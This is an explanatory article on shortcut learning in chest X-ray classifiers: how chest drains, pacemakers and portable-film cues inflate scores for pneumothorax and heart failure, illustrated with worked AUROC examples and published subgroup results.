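# Shortcut learning from tubes, lines and cardiac devices in chest radiograph models

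## Chest radiographs, the devices visible on them, and the models that read them

A chest radiograph model takes a chest X-ray and gives each disease on a list a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means the disease is probably present. Researchers build these models by training a neural network on many old hospital X-rays, with labels drawn from radiologists' written reports. Many of the X-rays also show devices such as drains, catheters, breathing tubes and pacemakers. Sick patients have more of these devices than healthy ones, so a model can do well on its training data by detecting the devices instead of the disease. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning. The best-documented case is the chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung and so appears in patients whom doctors have already diagnosed with one.

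### How a chest film is made

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the chest to a detector on the other side. Air lets most of the beam through and appears dark on the image, while bone, fluid and metal stop more of it and appear pale. For a routine film, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam passes from back to front (a posteroanterior, or PA, view). Patients who cannot stand are X-rayed at the bedside with a portable machine. The beam then usually passes from front to back (an anteroposterior, or AP, view), with the patient propped up or lying on their back (supine).

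The same chest looks different in the two views. The heart sits towards the front, so on an AP film it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, warned that a model trained on too few AP films may classify this enlargement as disease. They also showed that fluid around the lung settles at the base with a curved upper edge when a patient is standing, but spreads out and makes half the chest look hazy when the patient is lying down. Air around the lung rises to the front of a supine chest, where it is easy to miss. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* used only supine films, partly because they are harder to interpret and show drains more often.

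Patients who get a tube or line tend to get a chest radiograph to check its position, which is partly why intensive-care films show so many devices. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2021), in *CLiP, catheter and line position dataset*, call the radiograph the gold standard for this check. They cite misplacement rates of up to 25% for breathing tubes in patients intubated outside the operating room, and report that about 2% of feeding tubes placed in intensive care enter the airways.

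### The devices and the diseases

A chest drain (also called a chest tube, intercostal drain or thoracic tube) is a plastic tube that a doctor inserts between the ribs to drain air or fluid from the pleural space, the thin gap between the lung and the chest wall. On a radiograph, it appears as a pale tube entering from the side of the chest, usually with a brighter stripe along its length. According to Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, doctors usually place a drain high and towards the front to remove air, and low and towards the back to remove fluid.

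A central line is a much thinner catheter whose tip lies in a large vein near the heart. Doctors use it to give drugs and fluids. It appears as a thin pale line that runs from the neck, collarbone or arm down beside the spine to just above the heart. Some central lines connect to a small reservoir under the skin, called a port.

An endotracheal tube carries air from a ventilator into the windpipe. It shows as a wide tube in the midline, and its tip should sit 5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides, give or take 2 cm. A feeding tube is narrower and longer, and runs from the nose through the esophagus into the stomach. Its tip is often below the lower edge of the image.

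A pacemaker is a metal case under the skin, usually just below the collarbone, with one or more wires (leads) that run through a vein into the heart. It is among the brightest objects on a chest radiograph. ECG electrodes are stickers on the skin that record the heart's rhythm. They and their cables lie outside the body, but a radiograph flattens everything in the beam's path into one image, so the cables seem to cross the lungs. Sternal wires are small metal loops that surgeons use to close the breastbone after open-heart surgery. They form a column down the middle of the chest and normally stay in for life.

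The diseases that matter most here are these:

- Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse.
- Atelectasis is a loss of air from part or all of a lung, which shrinks and looks denser.
- Pleural effusion is fluid in the pleural space.
- Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.
- Heart failure is a state in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, often with a large heart and fluid in the lungs.

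Bustos and colleagues separate findings, which a radiologist can assert from the image alone, from diagnoses, which also need the patient's history or other tests. In their scheme, pneumothorax is a finding and heart failure is a diagnosis.

### Labels mined from reports

Training a model requires a label for every film, and labelling hundreds of thousands of films by hand would take more time than radiologists can spare. Developers usually extract the labels from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that searches each report's summary for phrases naming any of 14 observations, uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per observation. The program has to test for uncertainty before it tests for negatives, because phrases such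 as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" express uncertainty but contain a word that normally signals a negative.

Such programs agree well with the text of the reports. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, had two annotators mark up 900 reports to test their labelling method. When the method recorded a pneumothorax, the report described one 94% of the time, and the method caught 99% of the pneumothoraces described in the reports. These figures measure agreement with the report, which can differ from the image. In *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays*, two emergency physicians reviewed films labelled as pneumothorax from the same collection and found that some showed no pneumothorax. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found that a skull X-ray in a different collection had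 lung diseases among its labels.

Radiology reports record devices less reliably than diseases. Bustos and colleagues note that radiologists do not mention pacemakers or catheters consistently, and that whether they do depends on the clinical context, the department that requested the radiograph and the radiologist's workload. The CheXpert training labels mark each observation in a study as positive, negative or uncertain, so a device that the report omits counts as absent.

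### Five public datasets

Five public collections recur in research on this problem.

NIH-CXR14 is the enlarged version of the collection that Wang and colleagues built from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health. None of its 14 labels is for a device. One of their sample reports describes a port and a chest drain, both still in place, and states that there is no pneumothorax, but the only label the labelling program extracted was "Infiltration", a word for patchy shadowing in the lung.

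Tang and colleagues later filled part of this gap. They used an algorithm to select NIH films that were likely to contain catheters, and 43 doctors then labelled the endotracheal tubes, feeding tubes and central lines on 30,083 of them. These films come from only 3,791 patients, an average of nearly eight per patient, compared with 3.6 in NIH-CXR14 as a whole. Patients with lines and tubes are evidently X-rayed repeatedly, so they supply far more than their share of the images. The project did not cover chest drains, which other groups have labelled separately.

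CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, has 14 labels, one of which, "Support Devices", covers hardware of every kind. This label is the most common, positive in 56.4% of training studies (a study is one examination, which may include several films), compared with 9.2% for pneumothorax. MIMIC-CXR covers patients admitted to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, labelled it with the same 14 categories and found support devices in 28.8% of studies. It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two hospitals comes from the patients and how much from the way reports are written. Both datasets give a pacemaker and a chest drain the same label, so neither can show on its own whether a model responds to drains in particular.

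PadChest, from San Juan Hospital in Alicante, has much more specific labels. Physicians labelled 27,593 of its reports by hand, and a neural network trained on those reports labelled the rest. The labels include central lines (6,104 studies), feeding tubes (5,827), pacemakers (2,614), endotracheal tubes (2,456) and chest drains (607). Bustos and colleagues added these device labels so that researchers could check whether devices distort predictions of disease. PadChest has only 440 studies with pneumothorax, which makes it less useful for studying shortcuts from devices.

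SIIM-ACR is named after the two American radiology societies that ran a competition with it in 2019. *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation* describes it as a subset of the NIH collection that radiologists re-annotated. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* explains that they outlined each pneumothorax on the image. SIIM-ACR is therefore the only one of the five datasets built around the disease's location. The release listed in *Deep Learning-Based Computer-Aided Pneumothorax Detection Using Chest X-ray Images* contains the images and the encoded outlines, but no file for devices.

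| Dataset | Size | Source | Device labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR14 | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | National Institutes of Health, 1992–2015 | None at release; Tang and colleagues added tubes and central lines for 30,083 images |
| CheXpert | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | One label for all support devices |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 images, 227,827 studies | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 2011–2016 | One label for all support devices |
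| PadChest | 160,868 images, 67,625 patients | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, 2009–2017 | Separate labels by type of device |
| SIIM-ACR | About 12,000 images | Subset of NIH-CXR14 | None; outlines of pneumothorax only |

### How a classifier learns from the labels

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for that image. In the first layers a neuron typically responds to edges and textures, and in later layers to larger patterns, which may include a rib, a heart border or a tube. (Researchers have ways of naming neurons after the patterns that activate them, and some of the names are devices.) The last layer turns the final activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$ into a disease score:

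$$p = \sigma(w_1a_1 + \dots + w_na_n + b)$$

Here the $w$'s are weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

At the start of training the disease weights are close to arbitrary. The training procedure compares each score with the label $y$, which is 1 if the report gave the disease as present and 0 if not, and computes a penalty:

$$-[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$$

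For a film with the label 1, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over many batches of films. Irvin and colleagues sum the penalty over all 14 observations. Their simplest version skips uncertain labels, and other versions count them as 0 or 1.

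The training penalty does not depend on where in the radiograph the evidence lies. If using a tube lowers the penalty as much as using the edge of a collapsed lung, training will adjust the weights to use the tube just as readily.

### Shortcuts, and how to score a model

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease the model is meant to detect. *Detecting shortcuts in medical images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from other parts of medicine, including the pen marks doctors draw beside suspicious moles. It also notes that the literature uses several names for the problem, including artefact, bias and hidden stratification, which makes related work hard to find. Bustos and colleagues had already listed tubes and catheters in 2019 among the features that models exploit instead of real signs of disease.

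The usual measure of a model's quality does not detect this. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random film with the disease above a random film without it. A perfect model reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In an invented example, three films show a pneumothorax and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two do not and score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of one film with a pneumothorax and one without, the film with the pneumothorax scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

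Now suppose that the films scoring 0.9 and 0.8 both contain a chest drain and the other three contain none. Against the same two healthy films, the AUROC is 1 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.5 for pneumothorax without one. The overall AUROC of 0.83 is the average of the two, weighted by the number of diseased films in each group. It would look respectable in a published table, even though the model did no better than chance on the one untreated patient with pneumothorax.

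Five films cannot establish the cause. The two patients with drains might have had larger pneumothoraces that any reader would spot, and the model might have ignored the drains altogether. A high disease score, such as 0.9, could reflect either the disease or the hardware, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

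## How a device becomes a cue for a disease

A device can predict a disease label because it treats the disease, because it is a sign of a chronic illness that often accompanies the disease, or because it indicates how sick the patient is and where in the hospital they are. All three correlations are real in the training data, but each fails in different patients.

### Three routes from device to label

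The chest drain becomes a cue most directly, because doctors insert it to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) they have already diagnosed. The drain appears on the next radiograph, the radiologist's report still mentions the pneumothorax, and the labelling program marks the film as positive. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found that 80% of the pneumothorax films in their NIH test set contained a drain. Repeat films taken after treatment probably account for part of this.

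The link from drain to pneumothorax is weaker. PadChest has 167 more studies with a drain than with a pneumothorax, so at least 167 studies show a drain without a pneumothorax. Some drains remove fluid, and others are still in place after the lung has re-expanded.

Long-standing heart disease can disturb the heart's rhythm, which a pacemaker treats, and can also weaken the heart until it fails. Pacemakers and heart failure can therefore occur together without either causing the other. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, use this pair to illustrate what they call skew, a difference in how common a disease is among patients with and without some attribute. Their test with pacemakers was inconclusive because few of their patients had one. A pacemaker stays in for years and looks the same whether or not the heart is failing when the X-ray is taken.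 A model that relies on it will tend to misdiagnose heart failure patients who have no pacemaker, and pacemaker patients who are breathless for another reason, such as pneumonia.

Central lines, ECG leads and portable films are mostly signs of severe illness. Very sick patients go to a ward or intensive care, where staff attach electrodes, insert lines and bring the X-ray machine to the bed. These patients are also more likely to have pneumonia, an effusion or an enlarged heart. The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows heat maps from a model that scores NIH films for cardiomegaly. On one film, both the heart and the word "PORTABLE" printed near the edge raised the score. On a film from a non-portable machine, the area around the side marker lowered it.

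Sometimes the cue comes from the X-ray machine or the image archive rather than from anything attached to the patient. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a network that could tell one hospital's inpatient portable films from its emergency department ones with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates differed between the two groups. The researchers learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive held the emergency films with black and white reversed.

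*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) uses a coarser grouping, with signs of treatment and related disease in one class and information about the hospital or scanner in another. Testing a model at a new hospital can expose its reliance on a scanner, because the correlation between the scanner and the disease will often vanish there. But the blog post points out that doctors everywhere order portable films for patients too sick to get out of bed, so a model that uses this cue could still do well at other hospitals. The same should hold for chest drains, since doctors everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax.

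*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) explains that the way films enter a dataset can also create a correlation. Suppose a hospital takes films only to check a new central line or because a doctor suspects pneumonia. Every film without a new line then comes from a patient with suspected pneumonia. In that dataset, a central line would predict the absence of pneumonia, even if the two were unrelated among the hospital's patients. It is therefore risky to guess whether a device will raise or lower a model's score without counting how often the device and the disease appear together in the films.

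### Why training picks up the device

A chest drain is a bright tube with smooth edges, and it looks much the same in every patient. A pneumothorax varies in position and size, and may show only as a hair-thin line where the lung has come away from the chest wall. If both predict the label equally well, the training loss favours neither, and experiments suggest that which one the model learns depends mostly on which is easier to learn.

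In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial datasets with a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and they varied how predictive the shortcut was and how strongly it was amplified in the input. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, networks could rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was small in purely linear models.

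They also drew a circle and a square on each image, with colours that predicted the label, and found that a standard image network favoured the larger shape. Contrast and uniformity favour a drain over a pneumothorax as a cue, but size does not obviously do so, since a large pneumothorax covers more of the film than a tube does. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports a similar ranking among equally valid cues. For example, networks tended to choose colour over orientation.

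A network can fail to learn the real feature when a spurious one is easier to learn. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked two small pictures, the bottom one showing clothing, so that each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a network on the pairs and then blanked out the top picture. The network's accuracy on the clothing was still 99% when the top pictures had been photographs of planes and cars, which are harder to classify than clothing. It fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, when they had been handwritten digits, which are easier. By this account, a barely visible catheter could correlate with a disease as strongly as a drain does and do no harm, because the model would learn to detect the disease first.

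Murali and colleagues then looked at real drains in the NIH films. They measured how easy each film was to classify by its "prediction depth", the layer of the network after which the answer stopped changing. They got the answer at each layer from the labels of the films with the most similar activations. The average depth was 53 for a set in which every pneumothorax film had a drain and 75 for a set in which none did, with the same healthy films in both. For some films, the answer settled as early as layer 4, even after only one pass through the training data. Heat maps for the early layers highlighted drains and irrelevant marks. These results fit the idea that drains are easy to learn, but the two sets contained different pneumothoraces, and the ones with drains may have been easier to classify for other reasons, such as their size.

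More data might be expected to solve the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost, $L + N D$. Here $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training films, and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per film that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A rule based on the lung's edge is more complex than a rule based on the drain, so it wins only when

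$$N > \frac{L_{\text{edge}} - L_{\text{drain}}}{D_{\text{drain}} - D_{\text{edge}}}$$

As an invented example, if the edge rule takes 4,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per film, its savings offset the extra length after 20,000 films. If it saves only 0.02 bits per film, that takes 200,000 films. The saving is small when nearly every pneumothorax has a drain, because the two rules then agree on most films. The theory also predicts that with even more data, networks will switch to a complex rule that combines every useful cue, including cues to where the data came from. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, so their results can't be used to set a safe number of radiographs.

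### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 films with a pneumothorax and 1,000 without, and drains appear in 75% of the pneumothorax films and 25% of the others. Kina and Petersen (2026) also used these proportions to train models in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 750 | 250 |
| No drain | 250 | 750 |

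Now take a rule that gives every film with a drain a high score and every other film a low one. Draw one film with a pneumothorax and one without. The chance that only the pneumothorax film has a drain is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625. The chance that both films have a drain or neither does is 0.375, and AUROC counts these ties as half. The total is 0.75, and a shorter formula gives the same answer:

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.75 - 0.25}{2} = 0.75$$

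The rule reaches an AUROC of 0.75 without using the appearance of the lungs, but it misses all 250 pneumothoraces without a drain. On a test set where drains are equally common in films with and without a pneumothorax, its AUROC falls to 0.50.

Half of the films in this training set show a pneumothorax, far more than a hospital would see. At a prevalence of 5%, 500 of 10,000 films would show one. Of those 500, 375 would have a drain, as would 2,375 of the other 9,500. Of the 2,750 films with a drain, 13.6% would therefore show a pneumothorax. The AUROC would still be 0.75, because it does not depend on prevalence. The 13.6% depends heavily on how many patients without a pneumothorax have drains. If 5% of them had one instead of 25%, the figure would be 44%.

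A real model is unlikely to use the drain alone. Suppose that it can also detect the edge of a collapsed lung, which it finds in 75% of the pneumothorax films and wrongly "finds" in 25% of the others, regardless of drains. On the balanced training set, a model that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. Using either cue alone lowers this to 0.56, and using both lowers it to 0.46. Training therefore rewards the model for adding the drain even if it can already detect the edge. The scores that minimise the penalty are these:

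| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Edge found | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No edge found | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A model that used only the edge would give an untreated patient with a detectable edge a score of 0.75. A model that also used the drain would give the same patient a score of 0.5. If the hospital set the alarm threshold at 0.6, the edge-only model would detect three-quarters of the untreated pneumothoraces and the combined model would detect none, even though the combined model has a higher overall AUROC (0.84 versus 0.75).

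Kina and Petersen describe how ordinary training matches a model's average score for films with drains, and for films without them, to the share of pneumothorax in each group of the training data. Here those shares are 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. If the shares are different among a hospital's patients, the scores will be wrong. For example, where pneumothorax is equally common with and without a drain, the scores will be too high for films with drains and too low for the rest.

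### Is it an error to use the device?

One could object that a drain is real evidence, since someone who knew nothing else about a patient in the example would be right to think a pneumothorax more likely after hearing about the drain. Hermann and colleagues note that when a shortcut and a core feature are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree. Jones and colleagues point out that human experts also use risk factors and background information. Jabbour and colleagues accept that some correlations, such as the higher risk of pneumonia in older adults, are worth learning because they hold across hospitals.

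Jones and colleagues suggest a rough test, which is to ask whether the link would still exist if the model were used in an unbiased setting. Age passes this test as a predictor of Alzheimer's disease. For a drain, the answer depends on which patients the model is used on. Drains will still appear with pneumothorax across all of a hospital's films, but hardly anyone who has just walked into the emergency department with chest pain has a drain, so the link is useless there.

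But the drain adds little even where the link persists. A drain-only rule gives every patient without a drain the same score, so its AUROC in that group is 0.5. The same is true among patients with drains. Their doctors want to know whether any air is left around the lung, and the drain is visible either way. The rule appears to work only because it separates treated patients from untreated ones, which doctors can do without a model.

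Whether a pacemaker counts as a shortcut is less clear. It is a sign of lasting heart disease, which raises the risk of heart failure, and the link would probably hold at another hospital. But the doctor usually knows already that the patient has a pacemaker or, in the case of a portable film, is too sick to stand. A doctor who adds that information to a model score that already includes it counts the same evidence twice.

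The harm from a drain shortcut also depends on the model's job. Relying on the drain is clearly an error in triage, where the model sorts a queue of films so that a radiologist reads the urgent ones first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stress that an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, whereas a treated one is usually benign. In the example above, the combined model would put treated patients with a detectable edge at the top of the queue, and would rank an untreated patient with the same edge equally with a treated patient who showed no edge.

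A model that drafts reports has to detect drains, because a radiologist's report should normally mention the drain and where it lies. Its statement about pneumothorax should still depend on the air in the pleural space. Developers can help keep the two findings apart by training the model with a separate label for drains. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial system trained this way, and they blame missing drain labels for part of the problem in other models. Even with a separate label, using the drain still lowers the model's training penalty for pneumothorax, and once the model has learned to detect drains for the report, that information is readily available to its pneumothorax score.

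## Detecting pneumothorax with and without a chest drain in view

Most of the published evidence on drains comes from subgroup tests, in which researchers measure a model's performance separately on pneumothorax films with and without a drain. The test requires only the model's scores and a drain label for each film, so outsiders can run it on a commercial product. But a performance gap between the two groups can have several causes, and the same model can show a large gap or none depending on which other films researchers compare them with.

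### How the subgroup test works

A subgroup test for drains has five steps:

1. Label every test film for whether a drain is visible.
2. Split the films that show a pneumothorax (the positives) into those with a drain and those without.
3. Choose which films without a pneumothorax (the negatives) to compare each group with.
4. Calculate each group's AUROC and its sensitivity, which is the share of positives that score above the alarm threshold.
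5. Estimate how much each figure could vary by chance. A common method is the bootstrap: draw films at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original, then recalculate the figure. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The choice of negatives makes a big difference. Take the combined model from the earlier worked example, which used both the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung and had an overall AUROC of 0.84. Its AUROC in each group would be:

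| Negatives used for comparison | Pneumothorax with a drain | Pneumothorax without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| All negatives | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Only negatives with the same drain status | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only negatives with the opposite drain status | 0.97 | 0.28 |

A model that used only the edge of the lung would score 0.75 in every cell.

When the comparison uses all negatives, the combined model has a gap of 0.28. Three-quarters of the negatives have no drain, so a treated patient outscores most of them partly because of the tube. When the comparison uses only negatives with the same drain status, the gap disappears, because the drain raises both scores in a pair or neither. The 0.75 correctly measures how well the model detects pneumothorax from the lungs, but the model still relies on the drain as much as before, so the equal scores don't show that drains have no effect. The harshest comparison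 uses only negatives with the opposite drain status. Its AUROC of 0.28 means that the model usually ranks a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with an untreated pneumothorax.

Sensitivity avoids this problem because it uses only positives. At the alarm threshold of 0.6, the combined model detects 75% of pneumothoraces with a drain and none of those without. It also wrongly flags 25% of negatives with a drain and none of those without. The size of the pneumothorax can't explain this second difference.

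A difference in size alone can easily produce a gap in sensitivity. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax on supine chest radiographs*, tested a commercial product against CT scans. It detected 97% of pneumothoraces more than 35 mm deep and 45% of the smaller ones. Doctors often leave small pneumothoraces to heal without a drain, which would make the treated ones larger on average. But a working drain removes the air, so by the next film a treated pneumothorax may be smaller than an untreated one. The only safe approach is to measure the size on each film and compare pneumothoraces of similar size.

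### The first results, on NIH films

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term hidden stratification for cases where a model performs poorly on an unlabelled subgroup and its overall score does not show it. In one example, a hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. To find such subgroups, they suggest having an expert list and label them in advance or review the model's mistakes, or having a program cluster the films and compare error rates between clusters.

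CheXNet is a 121-layer network trained on NIH films, and its developers had claimed that it matched radiologists at detecting pneumonia. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a copy of CheXNet noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled which pneumothorax films in the test set showed a drain. The copy's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without. When it flagged a film, it was right 90% of the time in the drain group and 60% of the time in the group without drains, although these percentages also depend on how common pneumothorax is in each group.

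The published figures aren't quite consistent. If the groups with and without a drain were compared with the same negatives, and 80% of the pneumothorax films had a drain, the overall AUROC should be about 0.91. A share of around 60% would fit the figures better. In the labels that Pedersen and colleagues used for the official NIH test films, the share is 63%. The share affects the overall AUROC but not the gap of 0.17 between the groups. It is less clear how much of that gap comes from differences in pneumothorax size.

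Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also showed that software could have found the subgroup without drain labels. They clustered the pneumothorax films by the activations in the network's final layers. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of films had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. The method failed on a collection of limb X-rays, where the clusters barely differed in how many films showed metal hardware. Better methods of this kind would be valuable because the groups in which models fail do not always match the patient information developers have, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out.

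### A larger test that recorded size

In 2020, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues published a much larger test in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence Pneumothorax Detection*. They collected 6,434 supine films, 1,652 of which showed a pneumothorax, and recorded its size and any drain. They ran CheXNet and a second algorithm, both trained on public datasets with labels mined from reports. For pneumothorax on one side of the chest, CheXNet's AUROC was 0.765 and the other algorithm's was 0.704. Both did better on large pneumothoraces. CheXNet's AUROC was 0.722 when the gap between the lung and the chest wall was under 1 cm and 0.818 when it was over 2 cm.

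*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on the same films, which came from a university hospital in Munich. Drains were present in 73% of patients with a pneumothorax on one side and 13% of patients without a pneumothorax. The share with a drain was almost the same for small, medium and large pneumothoraces (72%, 76% and 72%), so differences in size can't explain much of the gap in this collection.

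These were CheXNet's results when the positives and negatives had opposite drain status:

| Comparison | CheXNet's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pneumothorax without a drain, under 1 cm, against negatives with a drain | 0.593 (95% interval 0.542–0.644) |
| Pneumothorax without a drain, 1–2 cm, against negatives with a drain | 0.483 (0.418–0.548) |
| Pneumothorax without a drain, over 2 cm, against negatives with a drain | 0.550 (0.495–0.605) |
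| Pneumothorax with a drain, any size group, against negatives without one | 0.801 to 0.875 |

The study found no evidence that the model did better than chance on untreated pneumothoraces over 1 cm. An AUROC near 0.5 in this comparison suggests that a drain raised a film's score about as much as a pneumothorax did, so the result doesn't mean that the model couldn't detect pneumothorax.

Some of that rise may come from things that accompany drains. Patients with drains often have other tubes, and many have air under the skin, which shows as dark streaks and often occurs with pneumothorax. Errors in the reference labels could also contribute. Two medical students labelled the films, and a radiology resident reviewed the 10–20% they found questionable. If these readers missed a small pocket of air on a film with a drain, a correct high score from the model would have been counted as an error.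 But such mistakes would have to be very common to explain a difference this large.

Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 emergency department films, taken with patients standing and with no tubes in view. These are much closer to the films that a triage system would sort. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for the pooled readings of three radiology residents and 0.837 for those of residents from other specialties. Its developers had reported 0.889 on NIH films. Some of the drop is probably due to the change of hospital rather than the missing drains.

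### CheXpert and the CLIP-based models

CheXNet was trained on NIH films, so the gap could have been specific to that collection. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested this by training the same type of network on up to 24,000 CheXpert films, half of them with a pneumothorax. They then evaluated it on sets of 300 positives and 300 negatives from each collection. With the largest training set, the AUROC on CheXpert films was 0.847 when every positive had a drain and 0.767 when none did. On NIH films, the corresponding values were 0.811 and 0.655.

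In all of these tests, none of the 300 negatives had a drain. The figures for positives without a drain therefore measure how well untreated patients with and without pneumothorax can be told apart, which is what a triage system has to do. The figures for positives with a drain overstate performance, because the tube alone could separate them from the negatives. On CheXpert films, the gap between the two sets of figures shrank only slightly with more training data, from 0.104 with 4,000 films to 0.080 with 24,000. On NIH films it went from 0.171 to 0.156, a change too small to mean much given how much results varied between training runs. The researchers did not match the positives for pneumothorax size.

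More recent models learn from the text of reports as well as from images. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. A CLIP-based model converts images and text into lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when an image and a text belong together. To get a disease score without further training, the researchers compared each film with two phrases, one naming the disease and one indicating no findings, and calculated which matched more closely.

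They measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged films that really show the disease. Because this area depends on how common the disease is, they adjusted it:

$$\text{adjusted AUPRC} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{AUPRC})}{\log(\text{share of positives})}$$

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. On NIH films, five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher with drains than without. The exception was CXR-CLIP, but its AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR films was only 0.45, so it had little performance for a drain to improve. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of MedCLIP, one of the six models, and found a smaller gap. Their AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

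These results suggest that training on whole reports did not remove the problem, although it could in principle have reduced it, since many reports mention the drain and the pneumothorax separately. The results are weaker evidence than the Munich study because the drain labels for the negatives came from a classifier that made many mistakes.

### Models with little or no gap

Some models detect pneumothorax about equally well with and without a drain. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays for detection of missed pneumothorax*, combined three networks. One read an image cropped to the lungs. Another read four patches from the top and bottom of the lungs, where small pneumothoraces are most likely to appear. The third learned to outline the air, using films on which radiologists had already drawn its borders. They compared these with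 CheXNet on a public test set of 1,962 films:

| Model | AUROC with a drain | AUROC without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Network for the cropped lungs | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Network for the four patches | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| Network for outlining the air | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| All three combined | 0.960 | 0.948 |

Graf and colleagues also trained a separate network to detect drains, but its output does not enter the pneumothorax score, so it can't explain the small gap. The training data are a more likely reason, because the outlining network had to mark where the air was, and finding a drain would not have been enough. Cropping the image doesn't fully explain the gap either, since the patch network saw only parts of the lungs and still did worse without drains. A drain runs inside the chest, so a crop that keeps the lungs usually keeps some of the tube.

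The test set had only 39 pneumothoraces without a drain. A standard formula gives the combined model's 0.948 in that group a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05, so the result is consistent with either no gap or a moderate one.

Graf and colleagues also used the drain detector to look for pneumothoraces that radiologists had missed. From 20,000 studies, they kept the 62 in which the image model found a pneumothorax, the report did not mention one and the drain detector found no tube. A radiologist confirmed a missed pneumothorax in nine of them.

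The best-known counter-example is Annalise CXR, a commercial system trained on labels for 124 findings, including drains. Seah and colleagues tested it on 2,557 studies from Australian clinics and MIMIC-CXR. Three chest radiologists labelled each study, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports. For simple pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. The difference of 0.005 (interval −0.002 to 0.011) was well below 0.05, which the researchers had set as the smallest difference that would matter to doctors. Results were similar for tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart towards the other side of the chest, with an AUROC of 0.997 overall and 0.998 without a drain.

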